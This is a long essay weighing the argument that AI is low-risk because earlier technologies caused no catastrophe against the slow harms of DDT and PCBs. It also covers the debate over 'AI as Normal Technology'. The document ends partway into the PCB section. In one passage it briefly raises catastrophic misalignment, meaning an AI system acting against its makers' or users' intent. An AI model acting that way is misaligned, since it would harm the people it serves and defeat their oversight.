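# DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS: slow harms of industrial chemistry and the clean-record argument about AI

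## The clean-record argument and why chemistry bears on it

The clean-record argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because earlier technologies of comparable reach did not cause one. It comes up in disputes over how seriously governments and companies should take the worst outcomes that researchers have described for AI. People who make the argument usually cite machines such as steam engines, power stations and computers. They cite industrial chemistry less often, and its record is harder to call clean. Four materials in particular went into use across the world before governments accepted that they did serious harm: DDT, an insecticide; PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), oily liquids that manufacturers sealed into electrical equipment; asbestos, a fibrous mineral that withstands fire; and PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family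 of fluorine compounds used in non-stick pans, waterproof fabric and firefighting foam.

The argument takes its form from forecasting. Someone estimating how a project will go can study its details, which forecasters call the inside view, or ask how similar projects went, which they call the outside view. Collins, in *The outside view*, illustrates the difference with a textbook project for which one estimate came from the particulars of the book and a curriculum expert drew another from similar projects. The similar past cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred among them. The outside view has earned some respect because people habitually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and telling them about this error does not seem to correct it, as a blogger observed in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017).

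Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI belongs with past general-purpose technologies.
2. None of those technologies caused a catastrophe.
3. So the base rate of catastrophe is low, and the estimate for AI should be low too unless strong evidence points the other way.

This tidy form of the argument is a reconstruction. In debate, people tend to state the conclusion with an example or two and leave the premises unstated.

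The IMF (2025) defines a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy; electricity is the standard example. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* has a stricter test: the technology must start with much room for improvement, have many uses, eventually come into wide use, and spill over into the rest of society. Electricity, writing, agriculture, steam power, railroads and information technology all pass, though economic historians disagree about which technologies count.

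Many writers defend the first premise without the second. One, at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, asks whether AI might resemble the First Industrial Revolution or the digital revolution more than a "singularity", a point past which human life changes beyond recognition. That comparison supports no conclusion about catastrophe without a further claim about how the earlier revolutions turned out.

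The inference is also weaker than it looks, because the class is small. Suppose it has ten members, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. There would still be about a 60% chance that none of them did. Even if each had a 20% chance, there would be about a one in nine chance of no catastrophe. A clean record over ten cases therefore rules out very high risks but is only weak evidence against moderate ones.

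### What "clean" means

People who make the argument seldom say what would have counted as a catastrophe. The argument has at least three readings, and history supports some much better than others.

In its narrowest sense, a clean record means that no technology has wiped out humanity. This is true, but any observer would find the same, since nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone. People who worry about AI do hear the reply that the world has never ended before, but it is more a conversational retort than a worked-out position, and the formal version of the argument is a reconstruction.

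A second reading counts only global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, suggests a rough scale on which ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses would qualify. The investor Marc Andreessen comes close to this version in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he places AI in a line of inventions, from electric lighting to the internet, that set off panics about the end of the world or of society. His point is more about the fears than the technologies, and he grants that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, so he can't be cited in support of a stronger version.

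The broadest version of the clean-record argument is that no general-purpose technology has done serious harm worldwide. No careful writer seems to hold this version. The similar belief that technology has been good on balance is compatible with a great deal of damage along the way. The IMF's account of the Industrial Revolution, for example, includes Manchester's hand-loom weavers, whose wages collapsed and who had to work 18-hour days because of the power loom. The usual exceptions to the broadest version are climate change from fossil fuels, ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons, and leaded fuel. Chlorofluorocarbons and leaded fuel are both products of industrial chemistry.

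The argument becomes misleading when a speaker moves between these readings. "No technology has ever destroyed us" is true, but a listener may come away believing that no technology has ever done lasting harm to people on every continent. DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS have no bearing on extinction, but they bear directly on the broadest reading. On the middle reading, they raise the question of whether deaths that build up over fifty years, one patient at a time, count as a catastrophe in the way that ten million deaths in a year would.

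### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

The best-known case for grouping AI with earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies in the same sense as AI, and they expect AI to remain a tool under human control. Their reasons are about speed and institutions, so theirs is not a clean-record argument, though it is easy to mistake for one.

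Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to adopt them, and use then spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread. Their historical example is factory electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Owners benefited only after they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their cases is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the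 company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised.

This argument doesn't require past technologies to have been harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim they were. They cite the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution as precedent for what AI may bring, and the harms they consider likely include entrenched discrimination and mass surveillance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have typically had social effects that nobody predicted. They also say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They advise treating AI the way people treat other powerful general-purpose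 technologies.

They also reject the step the clean-record argument depends on, which is judging AI by how past technologies turned out. They point out that insurers can price car accidents because there are many similar past accidents to compare. For AI risk they find "no useful reference class nor precise models", and they conclude that published probabilities of disaster are personal judgments. They do call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intent) a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle it. They base that label on missing evidence, not on a count of past technologies that turned out well.

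Their case on safety relies on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explicitly base their view of jobs on slow diffusion and their view of misuse on resilience, so a reader can accept one argument and doubt the other. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, also present catastrophic risk as a question of how prepared societies are.

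The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress, disputes the claim about speed. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest adopters set the pace and that cautious hospitals are a poor guide to it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. The adopters who matter most in the group's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the group sees little that would slow the companies in particular.

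Gradual spread gives institutions time to adapt only if the harm becomes visible while they can still act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they compare transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the cause to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is so difficult to attribute that the research remains contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The history of industrial chemicals shows what can happen when harm is hard to attribute for decades and large sums are at stake. Most of these materials spread slowly enough by the standards of *AI as Normal Technology*, but regulators still acted late.

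### Reference-class tennis

The conclusion depends a lot on who picks the comparison. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes reference-class tennis, in which each side insists that its own examples belong in the class and the other side's don't. Someone who expects AI to go well can keep citing electricity, while an opponent can cite nuclear weapons or the fate of animal species that met a more intelligent one.

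Writers on AI compare it to different past technologies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares it to nuclear technology for irreversible global risk, to the Industrial Revolution for the reorganisation of work, and to fifty years of computing for continuity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the nuclear comparison only in part. They think accidents with otherwise benign AI are best compared to nuclear power, whose harms were local and whose builders faced a strong public backlash, and they reserve the comparison with nuclear weapons for military AI, which they treat separately. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, arguing that every earlier technology gave human minds better tools, while AI does some of the thinking itself. It also objects to reasoning from continuity at all. Many past predictions of rupture were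 wrong, it argues, but a rule that made every such prediction wrong would mean that no change could ever exceed the ones before it. The Roman poet Lucretius made a similar point when he wrote that a small river looks mighty to a man who has never seen a larger one.

That last objection is right that a record of continuity can't prove the next case will be continuous, but it gives no reason to expect a break.

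*The Outside View isn't magic* suggests that people stop arguing over which cases belong in the reference class and instead explain why the past cases went as they did. Its example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A minister who pays schools for better test scores should remember the law, but can do better by understanding that it holds because schools can raise scores without teaching children more. The law fails where the people with a motive to game a measure don't control it. A central bank can steer by national output, for example, because no single factory gains by falsifying its share.

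DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having gone wrong. How much this matters depends on the claim. If someone says that no widely used technology has done serious worldwide harm, one counterexample is enough to refute it, however it was found. But four notorious failures are almost no help in estimating how often technologies go wrong unless the successes are counted too. Readers can still learn a great deal from a hand-picked failure about how harm went unnoticed, and can then ask whether harm from AI could go unnoticed in a similar way.

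### Whether chemistry belongs in the class

Lists of general-purpose technologies, including Arena Magazine's, tend to leave chemistry out. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made the case for chemical engineering, as a discipline, in "Chemical Engineering as a General Purpose Technology", a 1998 essay in a volume on technology and growth edited by Elhanan Helpman. Chemical engineers had learned to break any production process into a small set of standard steps, such as distilling, filtering, drying and exchanging heat, which they called unit operations. An engineer who understood these steps could apply them in oil refining, fertiliser or plastics, and an improvement to one step could help every industry that used it.

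Chemistry does well on the four-part test. It had enormous room to improve, and its products reached farming, medicine, clothing, building and transport. Its spillovers are easy to document, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Tech Disruptions of the Past Teach Us Such Change Can Be Harmful* includes one contributor's account of the best-known example. A young British chemist trying to make quinine from coal tar produced a purple sludge that dyed silk permanently. The building blocks of that dye became foundations of chemical engineering and the drug industry, and almost every class of medicine now includes something derived from that chemistry.

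The doubt is that DDT is a single product of chemistry, not the whole field. A single compound can kill insects or insulate a transformer, but it fails the four-part test because it does not keep improving or prompt inventions across the economy as the electric motor did. PFAS come closest to passing, since they are a family of thousands of compounds with uses in many industries. PCBs also had more uses than their reputation suggests, but neither is a platform on which other industries build. Asbestos fits worst because it is mined, not synthesised.

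The reply is that a compound is to chemistry what a product is to AI. People who worry about AI worry about particular systems in particular uses, and a disaster with one of them would count against AI. It would be odd to count a chatbot's harms against AI but not DDT's harms against chemistry. The same rule has to apply to electricity and computers, whose products have also done harm.

Consistent counting also limits what critics of the clean-record argument can claim. If they count whole technologies, chemistry is one case, with an enormous benefit and a record that is plainly not clean on the broadest reading. If they count compounds, chemistry supplies tens of thousands of cases, and the four materials are a handful of failures among them. Critics are tempted to count compounds when looking for failures and technologies when working out the rate. Defenders can make the opposite mistake,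 crediting chemistry's successes to technology in general and blaming its failures on particular substances. Asbestos is best treated as an industrial material that raises the same questions of exposure and evidence, though it offers little evidence about chemistry as a discipline.

### The vocabulary of pollutants

The four materials all cause slow harm, which is damage that builds up over years, spreads over many people or places, and is hard to trace to its cause. The recognition lag is the time between a material's mass use and general acceptance that it does serious harm. Four properties help explain why the lag can be long, though a material need not have all four.

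Persistence is resistance to breaking down, in the environment or in the body. Scientists measure it by half-life, the time it takes for half of a given amount to disappear. If factories release the same amount of a substance every year and its half-life is ten years, the stock in the environment climbs towards about fourteen years' worth of releases. Ten years after the factories stop, half of that stock remains. If the half-life is one week, the stock never exceeds about ten days' worth, and it is nearly gone two months after the last release.

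Biomagnification is the rise in a substance's concentration at each step up a food chain. It happens when animals take in a substance with their food and excrete it slowly, often because it dissolves in fat. A small fish eats many plankton and keeps most of the substance they contained, and a larger fish eats many small fish. If each step multiplies the concentration by ten, four steps multiply it by ten thousand. A water test can then find a reassuringly low concentration while the birds at the top of the chain carry a heavy dose.

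Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of disease. If an illness takes thirty years to develop, doctors see almost no cases during the first thirty years of a material's use, however dangerous it is, and they keep seeing cases for thirty years after the last exposure. An early record of safety then reflects how little time has passed since people were first exposed. Latency is the property that matters most for asbestos.

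Long-range transport is the movement of a substance far from where it was released, by air, by ocean current or in the bodies of migrating animals. Some compounds evaporate in warm places, travel on the wind and condense in cold places, sometimes in many short stages. People in the Arctic can therefore have substances in their bodies that nobody used near them.

These properties are also the basis of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a treaty that governments adopted in 2001 and that took effect in 2004. "Organic" here means carbon-based, so the treaty does not cover asbestos, which is a mineral. Any member government can propose a substance. A committee of experts then checks it against criteria for persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and harm to health or the environment. The usual threshold for persistence is a half-life of more than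 two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. If the substance meets the criteria, the committee reviews its risks and the options for control, then recommends whether to list it, and the member governments decide together. Members must eliminate substances in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce releases of those in Annex C, which arise as unwanted by-products. A listing can include specific exemptions. The original list had twelve entries, most of them pesticides. PCBs were listed in Annexes A and C. DDT was the only entry in Annex B, because some countries still sprayed it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

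## DDT: the insecticide that thinned eggshells

DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a synthetic insecticide that kills by disrupting the nervous system. A chemist first made it in 1873 with no use in mind, and in 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered that it killed insects. It was cheap, it killed a wide range of species, and people could handle it without obvious ill effects. One application kept killing insects for months, and this persistence was useful but later made DDT a pollutant.

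The US military wanted to protect its troops from insect-borne disease, and DDT gained its reputation during an epidemic in Italy. Typhus, which body lice carry, broke out in Naples in October 1943. *DDT*, a history by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes how health teams treated 1.3 million people in three weeks and had the epidemic under control by January 1944. Müller received the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1948.

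American farmers and households began buying DDT in 1945. Farmers put it on cotton and many other crops, and towns sprayed it on marshes to kill mosquitoes and on elms to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. American use peaked in 1959 at about 80 million pounds.

Warnings about DDT came early. In 1946 two biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, reported that heavy spraying killed birds and fish, and advised users to apply as little as possible and keep it off lakes and streams. In 1948 the United States prohibited DDT inside dairies. In Sweden in the 1950s, flies died after touching dairy products. Even the speaker at Müller's prize-giving mentioned that flies were becoming resistant, but took this as a reason to develop more insecticides and counted DDT's persistence among its merits.

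Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the Fish and Wildlife Service, drew such findings together in *Silent Spring* (1962). Distillations' *Loud and Clear* calls it the first coherent account of what persistent chemicals do to the environment. In one of her cases, officials killed gnats at Clear Lake, California, with DDD, a close relative of DDT, at about one part in fifty million of water. Fish-eating grebes later died there with 1,600 parts per million of DDD in their fat.

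President Kennedy asked his science advisers to investigate, and in 1963 they recommended phasing out persistent pesticides. In 1966 campaigners on Long Island went to court to stop the county mosquito commission from spraying DDT, and some of them then founded the Environmental Defense Fund. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held seven months of hearings, after which the hearing examiner advised keeping DDT's remaining uses. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, overruled him in June 1972 and cancelled nearly all of those uses from the end of that year. American use had already fallen by more than four fifths, to about 13 million pounds in 1971, partly because many pests had become resistant.

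### One food chain, step by step

Charles Wurster, a founder of the Environmental Defense Fund, also worked on the best-known measurements of DDT in a food chain. Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson (1967), in *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary*, sampled a Long Island salt marsh that the county had sprayed against mosquitoes for about twenty years. They counted DDT and its breakdown products together, in parts per million of body weight. One path through their results runs like this:

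| Sample | DDT residues (parts per million) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.00005 | |
| Plankton | 0.04 | 800 times |
| Silverside (a small fish) | 0.23 | about 6 times |
| Needlefish (eats small fish) | 2.07 | 9 times |
| Cormorant (eats fish) | 26.4 | about 13 times |

The total increase is about 500,000 times. Only the later steps, which happen through eating, are biomagnification. Plankton absorb DDT directly from the water, because it dissolves in fat far more readily than in water and passes straight into living cells.

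The figures come from a small number of animals on a heavily sprayed marsh, and cormorants eat other fish besides needlefish, so another marsh would give different multiples. The overall pattern was still strong, with birds holding 10 to 100 times as much DDT as fish. Woodwell and colleagues noted that the highest concentrations approached those in animals dying of DDT poisoning.

DDT also travelled long distances. Cox cites an estimate that half of the DDT applied to crops may eventually evaporate. Risebrough, Menzel and colleagues (1967), in *DDT Residues in Pacific Sea Birds*, found DDT in the food chains of the open Pacific, where nobody had sprayed. In 1966, a Swedish laboratory that the government had funded to measure DDT also identified PCBs.

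Contamination near the source could fall quickly once spraying stopped. Cape May County, New Jersey, applied more than half a million pounds of DDT between 1946 and 1966, then stopped. *Organochlorine pesticide and polychlorinated biphenyl residues in selected fauna* (1977) reports that average residues in nine species from a salt marsh there fell by 84 to 99 percent between 1967 and 1973. Most forms of DDT had nearly vanished, but DDE, the breakdown product that turned out to matter most for birds, was still present in almost every sample.

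### Thin eggshells

Poisoning explained the dead robins found under sprayed elms, but not why birds of prey were vanishing from places where nobody found bodies. In Britain the investigation began with pigeon racers, who complained that peregrine falcons were killing too many of their birds. The biologist Derek Ratcliffe ran a national survey in 1961 and 1962 to check, and found that the number of peregrines had fallen. By 1963 fewer than half of the pre-war pairs remained. He had also been finding broken eggs in the nests.

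Ratcliffe used egg collections to find out whether the shells had changed. For generations, collectors had blown the contents out of wild birds' eggs and kept the shells with a record of the date and place. He couldn't break the shells open to measure their thickness, so he divided each shell's weight by its length times its breadth to get a rough index of thickness. He published the results in *Nature* in 1967. The peregrine's index had held steady from 1900 until about 1947, then dropped by almost a fifth. Sparrowhawk shells had thinned too.

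The American ecologist Joseph Hickey and his student Daniel Anderson repeated the exercise with more than 1,700 eggs from museums and private collections, and published the results in *Science* in 1968. Bald eagle, osprey and peregrine shells had thinned in collapsing populations, by 19 percent or more in some places, and the thinning again began in 1947. Species that were not declining showed no such change. Hickey and Anderson also collected herring gull eggs in five states and found that eggs with more DDE had thinner shells.

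The date the thinning began was the strongest clue, since DDT had gone on general sale only a year or two earlier on both sides of the Atlantic. But other things also changed after the war, and only an experiment could settle the cause. Biologists at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center in Maryland fed DDE to captive mallards and reported in 1969 that the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells, cracked more of them and hatched fewer young. The following year Stanley Wiemeyer and Richard Porter reported that kestrels (small falcons) on a diet containing DDE laid eggs with shells about 10 percent thinner than those of kestrels on clean food. Species differ widely in sensitivity, and a poultry test would have missed the problem. Chickens and quail hardly reacted, and defenders of DDT emphasized those results.

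A female bird forms an eggshell in less than a day, in a part of the egg duct called the shell gland. The gland draws calcium and bicarbonate from her blood and deposits them as calcium carbonate around the egg. An early theory was that DDT made the liver break down oestrogen, the hormone that controls her calcium stores. Later work found that DDE appears to act on the gland itself, reducing its production of prostaglandins, signalling molecules that help move calcium and bicarbonate across the gland wall. The bird has enough calcium in her blood, but less of it reaches the egg. Thin shells crack under the weight of the sitting parent or let too much water escape. Peregrine populations generally shrank once their shells had thinned by about 17 percent over several years.

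Most of the affected species recovered after the bans. Britain had more peregrines by the 1990s than before the war. Bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska went from fewer than 500 nesting pairs in 1963 to nearly 9,800 in 2007. In the Baltic, white-tailed eagles began breeding successfully again after Sweden stopped most uses of DDT around 1970.

DDT wasn't the only cause of the declines, so its removal doesn't fully explain the recoveries. The British peregrine population crashed in the late 1950s, several years after the shells thinned, while farmers were treating seed with dieldrin, a related insecticide that killed adult birds. Many ornithologists think dieldrin did more damage in Britain and DDE more in North America. American biologists also released thousands of captive-bred peregrines, and legal protection reduced the shooting of eagles. The evidence that DDE thins shells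 is much firmer than any estimate of how much it reduced bird populations.

By 1955 eggshells had been thinning for eight years, but DDT still looked like a success by almost any measure. Work on it had won a Nobel Prize, typhus and malaria were declining, and the people whom health teams had dusted with it seemed well. The evidence of thinning survived in the collections of egg collectors, whose hobby many conservationists despised, but nobody thought to weigh the shells until twenty years after the thinning began.

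### The evidence in people

Carson also feared that pesticides caused cancer. The evidence that DDT does so is much weaker than the evidence that it harms birds, as critics such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky have stressed. The most informative research uses blood collected while Americans were still heavily exposed. The Child Health and Development Studies began enrolling pregnant women around Oakland, California, in 1959 and kept frozen samples of their blood. Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, identified 129 of these women who developed breast cancer before the age of 50 and matched each to a woman of the same birth year who had not. They measured DDT in both women's stored blood, which was usually drawn within three days of childbirth and typically 17 years before the diagnosis.

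The risk seemed to depend on age at first exposure. Among women who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945, those in the top third for DDT had 5.4 times the odds of breast cancer of those in the bottom third. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.7 to 17.1. Women who were older in 1945 showed no increase. Breast tissue is most vulnerable while it is developing, and atomic bomb survivors who were under 20 at the time of the bombings also had the greatest excess of breast cancer. Cohn and colleagues argued that the effect of age could explain why most earlier studies had found nothing. Those studies usually took blood from middle-aged women years after DDT use had fallen, and many measured only DDE, which people also absorb directly from food.

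Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, objected that the fivefold figure appeared only after the researchers had narrowed the sample to younger women and adjusted for a second form of DDT, a contaminant of the commercial product. The published tables confirm this. Without the adjustment, the odds for the younger women were 1.9 times higher, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.2, which is compatible with no effect. Cohn, Cirillo and colleagues (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, replied that the body clears the contaminant fastest, so it mainly reflects recent exposure, and adjusting for it should isolate the DDT that a woman had carried for longer. The argument is reasonable, and the team had planned from the start to look at age. But the fivefold figure depends on accepting the argument, and the sample is small.

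The same researchers later studied these women's daughters. *DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* (2015) compares 118 daughters who had breast cancer by the age of 52 with 354 who did not, from a group of 9,300. Daughters whose mothers were in the top quarter for the contaminant had 3.7 times the odds of breast cancer of those whose mothers were in the bottom quarter (interval 1.5 to 9.0). In the mothers, however, the contaminant had been associated with lower risk. Exposure in the womb may well act differently from exposure in childhood, but the second study is more a new finding than a confirmation of the first. A senior officer of the American Cancer Society told KQED that the sample was small and that there might be few chances to repeat the work.

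A third study, in 2019, added women from the original group who were diagnosed between 50 and 54. DeRosier (2019) reports that women first exposed in infancy had 3.7 times the odds of cancer before menopause (1.22 to 11.26), but 0.56 times the odds (0.26 to 1.19) in the older group. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *DDT Exposure Tied to Breast Cancer Risk for All Women*, Cohn suggests that cancer appears around 40 years after first exposure, which would fit a risk that was no longer raised by age 50 in women exposed as babies. It would also mean that much of the harm came decades after the ban. The pattern might also be noise, since the researchers divided a few hundred cases into small groups.

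Studies elsewhere give little support for a risk from adult exposure. *Exposure to environmental chemicals and cancer risk*, a review of Japanese evidence, finds no association between breast cancer and DDT at the levels in the general adult population, in line with most of more than 40 earlier studies. IARC (2015), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), convened 26 experts from 13 countries to review DDT and two other pesticides, and they moved DDT from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic. According to the Occupational Cancer Research Centre (2015), they had sufficient evidence from animals and limited evidence from people, with associations for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, testicular cancer and liver cancer. ecancer reported that they found no overall association between breast cancer and DDT in blood or fat. IARC's categories rank how good the evidence is that something can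 cause cancer, so this one doesn't measure how many cancers DDT has caused.

Research on pregnancy and infancy raises similar concerns and has similar limits. Bouwman and colleagues cite an American study in which women with high DDE in their blood had 3.1 times the odds of a premature birth, though other studies had conflicting results. They also cite a South African study in which mothers in villages sprayed against malaria were 33 percent more likely to have a son with a defect of the genitals or urinary tract.

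### Malaria and the disputed death tolls

DDT's greatest benefit came from spraying the inside walls of houses. Malaria mosquitoes rest on walls, and one that bites an infected person cannot infect anyone else for about twelve days. An insecticide that shortens her life therefore cuts transmission steeply, even if she has already bitten someone. WHO built its global eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s on this method.

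*State of the evidence 2017*, a review otherwise critical of DDT, says DDT is credited with eradicating malaria in the United States and Europe. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to fewer than twenty in 1963. In India, they fell from an estimated 75 million a year in the late 1940s to about 100,000 by the mid-1960s. Drugs, drainage and better housing helped in some places, but the speed of these declines is hard to explain without the spraying.

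The most quoted estimate of the lives DDT saved is almost certainly too high. In 1970 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that DDT had prevented 500 million deaths from malaria in little more than two decades. That would be over 20 million a year, but historians estimate that malaria killed closer to three million people a year worldwide before the spraying. If DDT had prevented all of those deaths for 25 years, the total would be about 75 million. Population growth would raise that total, but not to 500 million. The committee may have confused cases with deaths. Saving tens of millions of lives would still be one of the largest benefits anyone has claimed for a single chemical.

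Resistance to DDT limited the gains. Reports of resistant insects were common by 1951, and resistance helped lead WHO to abandon the eradication campaign in 1969. Farm spraying worsened resistance in some countries by exposing mosquitoes that bred near treated fields long before anyone sprayed a house. Ceylon had stopped spraying once malaria seemed beaten, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases again.

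Since the 1990s some campaigners have claimed that Carson and the bans killed millions of people by taking DDT away from poor countries. The novelist Michael Crichton gave the claim a large audience in *State of Fear* (2004). The dates don't fit the claim well, because WHO gave up on malaria eradication three years before the American ban. That ban applied to American uses, mostly on cotton, and manufacturers could still export DDT. The eradication campaign had also largely bypassed tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. Restricting farm use may even have helped malaria control by slowing mosquitoes' resistance to DDT.

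Part of the claim is more defensible. Some aid donors were reluctant to pay for DDT, and during the treaty negotiations of the late 1990s environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out. South Africa's experience is the clearest example of the harm that could have done. The country stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, a different class of insecticide. A mosquito species that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT then returned. Annual cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, when the government brought DDT back. Cases fell again, but health officials in the worst-hit province also introduced a better drug in 2001, so DDT probably wasn't the only cause.

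The Stockholm Convention lets a country make or use DDT to control disease-carrying insects if it notifies the secretariat, follows WHO guidance and has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. Each country using DDT must report every three years on the amounts and conditions of use. The exemption has no end date, but member governments regularly review whether it is still necessary. The claim that an international ban took DDT from malaria programmes is therefore wrong about the law, though some campaigners may have wanted such a ban.

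### What replaced DDT, and who still uses it

Many farmers replaced DDT with organophosphates such as parathion and methyl parathion. These break down within days or weeks and don't build up in food chains, but they are far more dangerous to the people who handle them. They block an enzyme that nerves need to stop firing, and a large enough dose can kill by paralyzing the breathing muscles. In rats, the lethal dose of parathion is less than a tenth of that of DDT. Ruckelshaus knew about this risk when he signed the 1972 order, and he delayed its effect until the end of the year partly so that officials could teach farmers to handle the substitutes safely.

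This is an early case of regrettable substitution, in which a harmful substance is replaced with another that also proves harmful. The harm moved from eagles and the wider environment to farm workers. Pyrethroids, which came later, are much less toxic to people but very toxic to fish, and Bouwman and colleagues note that they raise their own health concerns. For malaria control, Manuel (2007) observed in *DDT and Breast Cancer Revisited* that few of the substitutes were as cheap or as effective as DDT.

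DDT lasts six to twelve months on a wall, longer than any other insecticide WHO recommends for spraying indoors. The dose is about 60 times that of a pyrethroid, and an average house receives 64 to 128 grams a year. People who live in sprayed houses are probably the most exposed group left. WHO concluded in 2011 that their DDT levels were generally below those of concern but exceeded them in some areas. It worried most about women who might pass DDT to a child in the womb or through breast milk.

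In the late 2000s, the world used more than 5,000 tonnes of DDT a year against disease, 82 percent of it in India. Nine African countries used it in 2008, and Ethiopia, Mozambique and Uganda reportedly stopped soon afterwards. The only registered producer is the Indian state company HIL, which committed to ending production by 2024, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Belarus's Ministry of Natural Resources (2022) reported that the treaty's expert group had concluded that year that countries relying on DDT might need to keep using it for now. The group met again in November 2024. According to Down To Earth's *DDT levels have declined in humans, environment since 2004*, UN monitoring has found that DDT levels in people and the environment have fallen since the treaty took effect in 2004. The same monitoring detected high levels of chemicals that manufacturers had introduced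 to replace other banned pollutants.

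## PCBs: a sealed industrial fluid that reached the Arctic

Manufacturers sold PCBs mostly for use inside sealed metal casings, whereas farmers and health officials released DDT on purpose. PCBs still turned up in Arctic wildlife and in people who had never handled them.

A PCB molecule consists of two linked rings of carbon atoms with between one and ten chlorine atoms attached. The number and position of the chlorine atoms vary, giving 209 forms, and commercial products were mixtures of them. Monsanto, the only American manufacturer, called its mixtures Aroclors and numbered most of them by the percentage of chlorine. Aroclor 1242 was an oily liquid, 1254 was like heavy molasses, and 1260 was like thick tar. Mixtures with more chlorine also broke down more slowly in the environment.

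Chemists first made PCBs in 1881, and factory production began in 1929, according to *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants*. Monsanto bought the Swan Chemical Company in 1930 and sent its first load of PCBs to General Electric the next year. Electrical engineers wanted PCBs for transformers, which change the voltage of a current. The liquid around a transformer's wire coils has to carry away heat and keep current from jumping between them. Mineral oil does both but burns, which is dangerous in a hospital or an office basement, whereas PCBs hardly burn. PCBs also let capacitors, which store electric charge, hold more of it in a smaller space. In Monsanto's *PCB Presentation to Corporate Development Committee*, a 1969 briefing for senior managers, staff judged that giving up PCBs would make transformers less safe, more expensive, larger or noisier, and that capacitor makers had no immediate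 replacement.

### How the fluid got out

Much of what Monsanto sold never went into a sealed casing. About a third of the 104 million pounds of Aroclors it sold worldwide each year were plasticizers, which keep materials such as paint and sealant flexible. Almost nine million pounds went into carbonless copy paper alone. Other customers put Aroclors in adhesives or swimming-pool paint. Distributors handled half of American plasticizer sales of the two most heavily chlorinated liquids, and Monsanto's staff admitted that these sales were difficult to police.

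Sealed equipment also leaked. Transformers cracked or caught fire, and scrap dealers drained the fluid onto the ground to get at the copper. Factories released PCBs in their waste water. In Britain, waste containing PCBs went into landfill, and PR Watch's *Monsanto Mulled PCB "Smokescreen"* describes an official investigation into polluted groundwater at one such site in south Wales.

PCBs then moved north on the wind, evaporating and condensing many times. They evaporate less readily in the cold, so over the years they build up towards the poles. Forms with fewer chlorine atoms evaporate more easily and travel furthest, while heavier ones tend to settle sooner. Ocean currents also carry some PCBs north.

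In the Arctic, PCBs pass from algae to fish to seals, becoming more concentrated at each step, as DDT does. In the late 1980s Éric Dewailly, a public health researcher in Quebec, tested breast milk from Inuit women in the far north of the province, who ate the meat and fat of seals and whales. He found about five times as much PCB in it as in milk from women in the industrial south. The preamble to the Stockholm Convention names Arctic indigenous communities as particularly at risk from pollutants of this kind.

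### Sick workers and a Swedish discovery

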